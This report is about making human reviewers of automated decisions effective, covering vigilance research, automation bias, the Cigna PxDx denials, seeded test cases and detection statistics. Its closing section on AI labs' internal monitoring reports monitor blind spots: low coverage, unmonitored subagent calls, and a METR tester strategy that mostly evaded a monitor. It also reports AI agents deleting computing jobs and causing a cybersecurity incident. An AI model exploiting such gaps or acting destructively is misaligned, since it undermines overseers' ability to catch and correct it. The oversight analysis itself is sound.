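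*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for some targets than for others helped them find the rare ones, although prevalence still had the stronger influence. False feedback can also reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, but an office that misled its reviewers about their work would soon lose their trust.

Reviewers sometimes miss a target because they press the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that after pressing "nothing here" many times in a row, people may press it again before they have finished looking. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that this did not help in every kind of search, but an "undo" button is still easy enough to add that it is worth including.

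### Attention over a long session

Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes the classic experiment on tired lookouts. Participants watched a pointer move step by step around a blank clock face and tried to spot the occasional jump of two steps. In a two-hour watch, they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. People who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests did not show this decline.

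Mackworth's participants had to notice a jump at the moment it happened. A benefit claim stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, which makes log review more like reading mammograms. Reviewers can look away for a minute without missing anything, so their performance may decline more slowly than a lookout's, or it may decline mainly because they start to skim.

Rest can restore a reviewer's concentration, but errors are just as rare in the queue when the reviewer returns. Breaks alone therefore do not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

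### Accepting the software's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads people to miss problems the aid didn't point out (errors of omission) and to follow the aid when it is wrong (errors of commission).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an aid that usually announced the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they knew that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

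Experienced reviewers are somewhat less likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience answered correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced answered correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

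In the benefits office, an error of omission can occur inside a flagged record. The flagger highlights a wrong date, and the reviewer corrects it but misses a wrong amount that the flagger did not highlight. Errors of commission harm people whose cases were decided correctly. If reviewers wrongly accepted just 5% of the 1,560 false alarms, they would make 78 sound decisions wrong each week while correcting 112 wrong ones.

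Automation bias is almost the reverse of alert fatigue, in which people dismiss correct flags, but one office can have both problems. Its reviewers might dismiss a familiar warning about duplicate claims and accept whatever a newly installed language model produces. A better display may not help, since it can raise reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak defence. Skitka's students made these errors even though they knew that the aid could fail. Hiding the flagger's conclusion until the reviewer has judged the evidence addresses the problem more directly, at least for errors of commission. To limit errors of omission, reviewers also have to check the parts of a record that the flagger did not highlight.

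### Shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most rarely watched an agent at work and relied on reviewing its output afterwards. They described four shortcuts.

Some reviewers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandon many of their planned steps. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if the tests were good enough, but tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

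The third shortcut was spot-checking, in which developers glanced over summaries, function names or lists of changed files for anything odd. This can catch a missing file, but unlike a random sample, it can't be used to estimate how many problems remain, because developers look where they already expect trouble.

Finally, developers trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although two models can miss the same error.

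One developer still read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Matching effort to the stakes is sensible. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and all of them had volunteered. Most gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check than a long trace. The interviews show how experienced people review when they are short of time, but not how many errors they miss by taking shortcuts.

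### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Developers choose their own shortcuts, but an employer can also build shortcuts into a reviewer's job. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, signed off on payment denials.

Cigna's PxDx system compares the code for a treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a medical director, who is a doctor, for denial. Former employees said medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

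According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that time, roughly 3,000 per working day. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled. At 1.2 seconds per record, the benefits office's reviewers could clear their 1,700 flags in 34 minutes.

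One of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. His is one case among hundreds of thousands, but it suggests that a second review may achieve little if the second reviewer works for the same organisation and applies the same rule.

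Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial, so appeals would have exposed few of the wrong ones. A low number of successful appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the denials were sound.

Cigna disputes much of this account. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra if the claim is denied. Denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all its claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the system, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors review the treatment, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before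 approving a denial.

These replies answer some of the criticism. A patient who has already had a cheap test faces less danger than one waiting for surgery, and a claim with the wrong code may need only a short check. But the company did not give its own figure for the time doctors spent. And a doctor who sees only codes can't tell that an unusual patient needed the test, however carefully the doctor reads them.

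### The lawsuit and the new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let other claims proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

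The same ruling narrowed the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Cigna produced evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs produced no contrary evidence. Patients can struggle to learn whether a person or a program decided their case, which is another reason to record this in the log.

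The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reduced the number of remaining plaintiffs from three to two in August 2026. Later that month, both sides asked for slightly later deadlines in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Their timetable would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with the last written arguments on that question due in March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. It has not yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

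Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the laws it reviewed share the principle that an insurer may use AI to help, but not as the sole basis for denying care.

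An insurer could technically satisfy a "sole basis" rule by having a doctor click to approve a denial. Arizona's law is stricter because it requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgement, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (2026) explains. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) adds that an insurer in Arizona may not rely solely on any other source to deny a claim. The phrase "any other source" matters because a rule limited to AI might not cover PxDx if a court accepted Cigna's description of it.

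Some states also have reporting rules. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Washington has required annual reports on AI-aided denials since June 2026, and that Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics from January 2027. These figures could reveal when an insurer's doctors never disagree with the software. A federal executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state rules on AI, so some of these laws may not last.

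### Eight tutors over three months

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who had almost no time per case, the eight university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed had a manageable workload and considerable freedom. They still came to see their reviews as a chore.

The tutors commented on students' conversations with an AI learning assistant in addition to teaching and marking. The students produced 2,493 conversations over the term. Researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires and held workshops in weeks 6 and 12. They assessed whether the work was stimulating, gave a sense of mastery, allowed autonomy, connected the tutors with other people and was tolerable.

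In the first workshop, tutors called the task boring and tiring. Most didn't know whether their comments changed anything. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one tutor noticed having called the same behaviour a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. As the term went on, the tutors mentioned the task less and less in their meetings.

The researchers made six changes in week 9:

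| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for the others | Created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Useful, but tutors wanted it more often |
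| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who couldn't reply | Allowed more direct help but created little connection |
| New instructions for the assistant | Changed its behaviour once, based on the tutors' comments | Gave the work a clearer purpose, but tutors wanted regular changes |

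The peer-sharing feature met a need that tutors had already tried to meet by sharing anonymised conversations in private channels. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery after the changes, but all except one rated the task's connection to other people the same as before or lower. The researchers suspect that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact they had with students.

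The new interface couldn't show tutors the effect of their comments because the comments had almost no effect. The lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them influence the assistant, so the assistant changed only once. One tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The interface also couldn't provide a standard for good answers. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge has to set one, or each reviewer will apply their own.

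The benefits office has the same problem. If one reviewer counts a letter posted too early as a serious error and another ignores it, a manager has to set a rule for such cases, because the interface can only show that the reviewers disagree.

Tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers measured how the work felt but not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can't show that more satisfied reviewers find more errors. The filter could even harm an error search, because if reviewers pick the most interesting records, nobody reads the dull ones. An office should therefore let reviewers choose records from only part of the queue and keep the random sample outside that part.

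Some tutors found the work more rewarding because they learned from the assistant's answers. But Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn a subject from a system may become less able to judge that system independently.

### The argument against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes the best-known case against these rules. He compared what 41 human oversight policies expect of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, because they defer to the software or override it in the wrong cases.

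Green then argues that an oversight rule that doesn't work is worse than none, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it, and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to that person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it, then submit the justification and evidence to public review.

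The main reply is that these failures come from badly designed jobs. On this view, people can oversee a system if they can see what it did, have the power to change the outcome, can concentrate and have a reason to care. Failures under rules that provide none of these conditions are therefore weak evidence that oversight would fail under rules that provide all four.

The Cigna case supports both sides. A doctor's signature made the denials look like medical decisions, much as Green would predict. But the doctors had no patient file and apparently spent about a second on each claim, so we can't tell from it what they would have found with ten minutes and the full record.

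The laboratory results favour Green more clearly. Participants in the prevalence experiments could see every image and had no employer pressing them to hurry, yet they missed nearly a third of rare targets, and forcing them to slow down didn't help. Some other remedies did raise the share they found. A supervisor who catches 70% of the errors he or she sees is still useful, provided nobody treats the rest of the log as safe.

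Reviewers need the authority to act on what they find. Staff at U.S. Bank correctly judged that its alert limits were hiding suspicious transactions, but the bank kept the limits and stopped testing them, so paying closer attention would not have helped.

Green is probably right about any rule that merely requires a person to be present. The reply describes a better job for reviewers, but nobody has yet shown in a working office that it raises the share of errors found in a large decision log. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, as Green does. The organisation should have to show how many errors its reviewers catch before it cites human review as a safeguard.

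### Working rules for a review team

An office has to organise the work before that evidence exists. Experiments support few of the following rules, and those experiments used simpler tasks than log review.

| Subject | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Set a time budget for each type of record and don't rank reviewers by speed | Plausible; slower responses alone failed in the laboratory |
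| Breaks | Interrupt long sessions | Tested on lookouts, plausible for records |
| Rotation | Alternate reading with other work, and change the types of claim each person reads | Plausible |
| Practice | Begin some sessions with a short set in which errors are common, and give the answers | Tested in the laboratory; raises false alarms too |
| Feedback on results | Tell reviewers what happened to each error they reported | Tutors asked for it; effect on errors found untested |
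| Authority | Let reviewers pause a type of decision | Plausible |
| Protected time | Keep review hours free of other duties | Plausible |

Practice takes little time. Ten labelled practice records a week would take each reviewer 50 minutes, so a team of four would read 40 fewer live records. If one in 22 of those is wrong, the team would see about two fewer errors. Practice would make up for that loss if it raised the share of errors reviewers recognise from 80% to just over 81%. The office should also track how often reviewers mark sound decisions as wrong. If that rate rose by one percentage point among the 1,560 false alarms, it would add about 16 such mistakes a week.

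If the office copied Mackworth's half-hour rests, it would need more than eight reviewers instead of four. Switching to other work, such as calling claimants or correcting payments, is a reasonable substitute for rest, and it lets reviewers see the people their decisions affect. To learn whether long sessions do harm, the office can compare how often second readers overturn judgements from the first and last hours of the day.

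The time budget should vary with the record, since a long agent trace needs more than five minutes and a simple date check needs less. Managers can still look into unusually fast work, but they should do so by rereading some of the cases, because a quick reviewer may be careless or may know the rules well.

Someone needs to keep other duties out of the time set aside for review. If telephone duty took up a fifth of the team's 167 hours, reviewers would have to leave 400 of the 2,000 records unread or spend four minutes on each record instead of five. Shorter reviews are harder to notice, because the progress count would still reach 2,000. The office should therefore report hours spent reviewing as well as records read.

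Authority to stop the system needs the most care, because stopping payments can hurt the claimants review is supposed to protect. If any two reviewers confirm the same fault in three records, the office could let them pause new refusals and reductions of that type, while existing payments continue at their old amounts. A manager could restart the system, but only after recording a reason and telling the reviewers. Reviewers would also see a result from their work, which the tutors did not.

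## Measuring whether reviewers and the interface work

An organisation that relies on human review should know how many errors its reviewers catch. Most offices instead have figures for how often reviewers agree with the machine, how fast they work and how many alerts they close, because the case system counts these automatically. A team can score well on all three while missing almost every error.

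### Three figures that mislead

In the running example, 140 of the week's 1,700 flags are correct. A reviewer who agreed with every flag would catch all 140 errors but wrongly mark 1,560 sound decisions as errors, while one who dismissed every flag would catch no errors and be right about 92% of the flags. A perfect reviewer would agree with 8.2% of the flags, but so would a reviewer who agreed with 140 flags chosen at random.

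Both of the careless reviewers could close all 1,700 flags in a morning, so counting closed flags or measuring speed would rank them above a colleague who stops to investigate. Long review times are also weak evidence of care, because a record can stay open on the screen while nobody reads it.

The number of errors found is a better measure, but it depends on how many errors there were to find. If the system improved and the flagged errors fell from 140 to 100, reviewers who still caught 80% of them would report 80 instead of 112, and a manager might think they had become careless. To measure skill, the office needs records whose correct answers it already knows. It can place some of these records, called seeded cases, in the queue unmarked and count how many the reviewers catch.

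### Threat image projection

Airports have used seeded cases for years, under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If so, it removes the added image and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records each added item as found or missed, and the share found is the screener's hit rate. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

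*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Some screeners get easier images by chance, so part of any difference in scores is luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The study estimated it by splitting each screener's results into two random halves and measuring how closely the halves agreed.

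About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is adequate for comparing groups or for a first indication. Before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is to reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability *r* grows when a person takes *k* times as many tests:

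new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Doubling 100 tests raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.90. The formula matched the airport's data closely.

The scores became less reliable over the four years because the average hit rate rose and the screeners' results bunched near the top. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 tests, more than any screener had taken. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had grown used to the same images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

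To check whether the scores reflected real ability, the study compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better scores also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, which was lower than their hit rate for projected items. A seeded hit rate is therefore more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

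The benefits office could replace 40 of its 2,000 weekly records with seeded errors, ten for each of four reviewers. If the 40 live records it dropped were the lowest-ranked flags, of which about one in 22 is wrong, the team would see about two fewer real errors. Each reviewer would need ten weeks to reach 100 seeds, if the airport's figures carry over to benefit claims. If the team caught 320 of the 400 seeds it judged in that time, the 95% interval for its hit rate would run from about 76% to 84%. The office can therefore measure how well the team works long before it can fairly rank individual reviewers.

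### Whether seeded cases keep people alert

Airports also hope that seeded threats keep screeners alert, since real bombs are so rare. The evidence for this is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes two laboratory experiments that compared seeding with double reading, in which two people examine each image. Volunteers searched images for a letter or a blurred disc that stood in for a tumour. With seeding, only one volunteer searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

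In the first experiment, people who saw the extra targets searched for about 23 seconds before deciding an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. In the second, they found more targets but raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they could tell targets from background better than the pairs, and the researchers didn't recommend a clinical trial.

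The kind of seeded record also matters. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a water bottle appeared as a target in 44% of bags, and people missed the rare gun as often as before. Frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one. Seeding records with wrong dates may therefore not help reviewers detect forged letters.

In the benefits office, about 7% of the decisions in the queue are already wrong, and adding the 40 seeded errors would raise that to 9%. This increase is probably too small to affect reviewers' attention much, so the office should judge the seeds by the measurements they provide.

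### What can go wrong with seeds

Reviewers may recognise a seed as a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and that 26% showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. If screeners learn to look for the flaws, their scores will rise without any improvement in their ability to find real weapons. An office can periodically ask reviewers which cases they thought were seeds. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the hit rate overstates how well they review real cases.

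Immediate feedback can create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who flags a bag because something looks wrong, then learns that the software added no fake threat to the image, may assume the bag is safe. A benefits office can avoid this by giving feedback in batches, after someone has dealt with the live records.

A test with too many errors also overestimates how well reviewers catch them, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A test in which half the records are wrong is a poor measure of how reviewers will do on a queue in which one in twelve is wrong. It is an even worse measure of how they will do on the random sample of unflagged records, where errors are rarer still.

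Reviewers may resent seeds, particularly if a low score can cost them money, as it can at some airports. A reviewer who is afraid of missing a seed has a reason to mark every doubtful record as wrong, which raises the hit rate and harms claimants. The office should tell reviewers that it uses seeds, who sees the scores and what happens after a low one. Telling them does little to weaken the test, because they still don't know which records are seeds. The software must also keep any correction to a seed from reaching a payment system or a claimant.

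Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms. The airport's software recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those were rejected correctly because they contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Without a false alarm rate, a hit rate can't distinguish a skilled screener from one who rejects almost every bag. An office testing its reviewers therefore needs to include records known to be correct as well as records known to be wrong.

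### Telling poor judgement from caution

Suppose the office prepares a test set of 50 known errors and 450 correct records. Its 10% error rate is close to the 8.2% rate among flagged records. Reading all 500 would take a reviewer about 42 hours, so the office mixes them into the normal queue over several months.

Reviewer A catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly marks 45 of the 450 sound records, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong records from sound ones and on how suspicious a record must seem before the reviewer marks it as wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that wrong records seem more suspicious on average, though the two groups overlap, and that the reviewer marks a record as wrong if it seems more suspicious than a personal cut-off.

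Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who can't tell wrong records from sound ones has a *d′* of zero. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is positive for a reviewer who needs strong evidence before marking a record. Both come from the function *z*, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

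*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

Two colleagues take the same test, and each catches 30 errors:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Sound records wrongly marked (of 450) | *d′* | *c* | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 89% |
| B | 30 | 14 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 93% |
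| C | 30 | 135 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 69% |

B and C have the same hit rate, but they need different help. B can tell wrong records from sound ones as well as A can, but marks a record only when the evidence is strong. The office could explain to B that a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary second look. Telling C the same thing would lead C to mark even more records that are sound. C needs training, more time or a screen that shows the evidence more clearly.

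Overall accuracy (last column) is a poor guide, because someone who cleared all 500 records without reading them would score 90%, one point more than A.

These figures are imprecise. A's hit rate is based on only 50 errors, so its 95% interval is about 67% to 89%, and a colleague who caught 35 of them might be just as good. The interval for *d′* is roughly 1.7 to 2.5 for A and 0.4 to 1.2 for C, so the difference between A and C is very unlikely to be due to chance.

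There is also a problem with the theory's usual assumption that impressions of wrong records vary as much as impressions of sound ones. Some errors are obvious and others are subtle, so wrong records probably vary more. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with professional airport screeners. When they told 31 screeners to reject bags more readily, *d′* fell, although the screeners' ability had presumably stayed the same. A related measure stayed constant:

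*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the spread of impressions for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. The estimate was 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.5 in a second with 124 screeners. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting *d*ₐ with *s* at 0.5 alongside *d′* when researchers can't measure the spread directly.

With that value, A scores 1.88, B 1.50 and C 0.65. B no longer matches A, and C is still far behind. By this measure, a reviewer with A's ability who was cautious enough to catch only 30 errors would wrongly mark about 3 sound records. B wrongly marked 14, so B may need some training as well as encouragement. An office can estimate its own value of *s* by asking reviewers how confident they are in each answer.

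A review should count as a hit only if the reviewer finds the actual error. If a claim has the right amount but the wrong date, a reviewer who rejects it because of the amount has made the right decision by luck. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a linked display and found that people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

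### Two readers for one record

Seeded cases contain only errors that someone anticipated. To learn how reviewers handle real errors, the office can give some records to two reviewers and compare their answers. The second reviewer must not see the first one's answer, because people tend to follow it.

Seeing the first reviewer's opinion can make a second reviewer less likely to disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two readers had examined. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the opinion was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the opinion made almost no difference.

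Blind reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls, and a slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). The number of cancers found did not clearly differ. Hospitals mostly chose their own method, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, so part of the difference probably comes from differences between the hospitals.

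Agreement between two readers needs the same care as agreement with a machine. The blind readers in this study agreed about 96.4% of women, which sounds reassuring until one looks at the recalls. Most women are healthy, and two readers who recalled women at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about 90.7% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

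κ = (0.964 − 0.907) ÷ (1 − 0.907) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. An office should publish kappa along with the share of marked records on which the second reader agrees, because most of the disagreements that matter involve marked records.

Double reading also finds errors, but it doubles the amount of reading. In 99,013 screenings described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader's recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer, a 13% increase in cancers found.

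The benefits office might do better than that. Its reviewers miss 28 errors among the 1,700 flagged records. If a second reader caught 80% of those, the office would find one more error for every 76 readings. Reading the 3,300 records just below the threshold would find one for every 138, at the same 80% rate. But the errors that one person misses are often hard for everyone. If the second reader caught only 40% of them, the office would find one more error for about every 150 readings, and the two options would be nearly equal. The office could learn which rate is closer by having a few hundred records read twice.

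### Cases without one right answer

Two careful reviewers may disagree about a disability claim because the rules leave room for judgement. If the office counts only one answer as correct, it measures how closely reviewers agree with whoever made the test.

Suppose five of the 50 errors in the test set are disputed, and reviewer A marked only one of those five. Excluding them raises A's hit rate from 80% (40 of 50) to 87% (39 of 45). The office should have several experienced people judge each test case independently, and calculate the hit rate only from cases they agree on. It can still show reviewers the disputed cases, but for those it should report the spread of answers instead of a score.

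Measuring agreement can also reveal a badly defined question. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners agreed well about whether a weapon was in an impossible position, with a coefficient of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.04 for whether the weapon's shape looked distorted, and the researchers left that question out of their later analysis. If reviewers agree as little about what makes an error "serious", the office needs a clearer rule before it can measure anyone's performance against it.

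### Following a case from the log to the correction

The flagger and the reviewers can each score well even when errors are lost between flagging and review. To detect these losses, the office has to put seeded cases into the decision log instead of the review queue and follow them through every stage.

Suppose an office seeds the log with 100 errors. The flagger marks 70 of them, but a filter meant to remove repeated flags wrongly drops seven. The other 63 reach reviewers, who mark 50 for correction. The flagger's recall of 70% and the reviewers' recognition rate of 79% are both normal. Multiplying them predicts that the office will catch 55 or 56 of the errors, but it catches only 50 because neither rate accounts for the flags the filter dropped.

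The office should also measure the delay between the decision and the correction, by reporting the share of all 100 seeded errors that reviewers marked within a set time. If they marked 38 within a week, the one-week figure is 38%. An average delay would be misleading because it would leave out the errors they never found.

AI companies face a similar problem with their own agents. Monitors, which are themselves AI models, read the traces of agents at work inside the company and flag suspicious ones for people to review afterwards. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, makes five recommendations in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. They involve synthetic attacks, which are test transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Most of them suit a benefits office too:

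| Recommendation for AI companies | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs that monitors read, by type of use | Share of decisions that the flagger examines, by type of claim |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person | Share of seeded errors that a reviewer opens |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Share of those that reviewers mark for correction |
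| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Days from decision to correction |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Use seeds that resemble real errors |

GovAI finds that outsiders can't judge AI companies' monitoring systems from what the companies publish. It knows of only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts among tens of millions of traces in five months, and none at the highest level. Without knowing what share of test cases the monitor catches, outsiders can't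 tell whether there was no serious misbehaviour or the monitor missed it.

Flagged cases can be lost before a researcher reads them, as Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview shows. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from the company's main monitor, and researchers read about 50 traces a week. Anthropic tested this stage by inserting five transcripts into a day's traffic, and four came through. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share that gets through runs from about 38% to 96%. The pipeline also failed to pass on two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, so measuring only flag rates would have counted both as successes.

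The same report supports the recommendation about realistic tests. The monitor flagged every transcript in one synthetic set but almost none of those that used the best strategy devised by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A flag rate is therefore of little use unless readers know what kind of cases it covers.

Coverage can matter more than either stage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of one type of internal traffic. All the incidents that led the company to raise its risk estimate occurred in that traffic. A monitor with a 0.2% chance of reading each step has about an 18% chance of reading at least one step of a 100-step incident. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs, and staff found out from the damage.

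*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports other gaps in monitoring. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls made by subagents (agents started by another agent). OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the cybersecurity tests in which its models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper adds that developers still don't disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

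Detection can take months, even at a company with Anthropic's resources. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a cybersecurity incident in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. This is useful but limited evidence that the scan works, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

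### A fair trial of two interfaces

The office can use the same measures to test whether a new interface helps. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors with the present interface, and the office hopes a new one will raise this to 88%. In the running example, reviewers would then find about 123 flagged errors a week instead of 112.

Each reviewer should use both interfaces, so that a difference in skill between two groups isn't mistaken for a difference between the interfaces. Half should start with the old interface and half with the new one, because people improve with practice and tire with time. The office also needs two sets of records so that nobody sees the same record twice, and each set should appear equally often in both interfaces.

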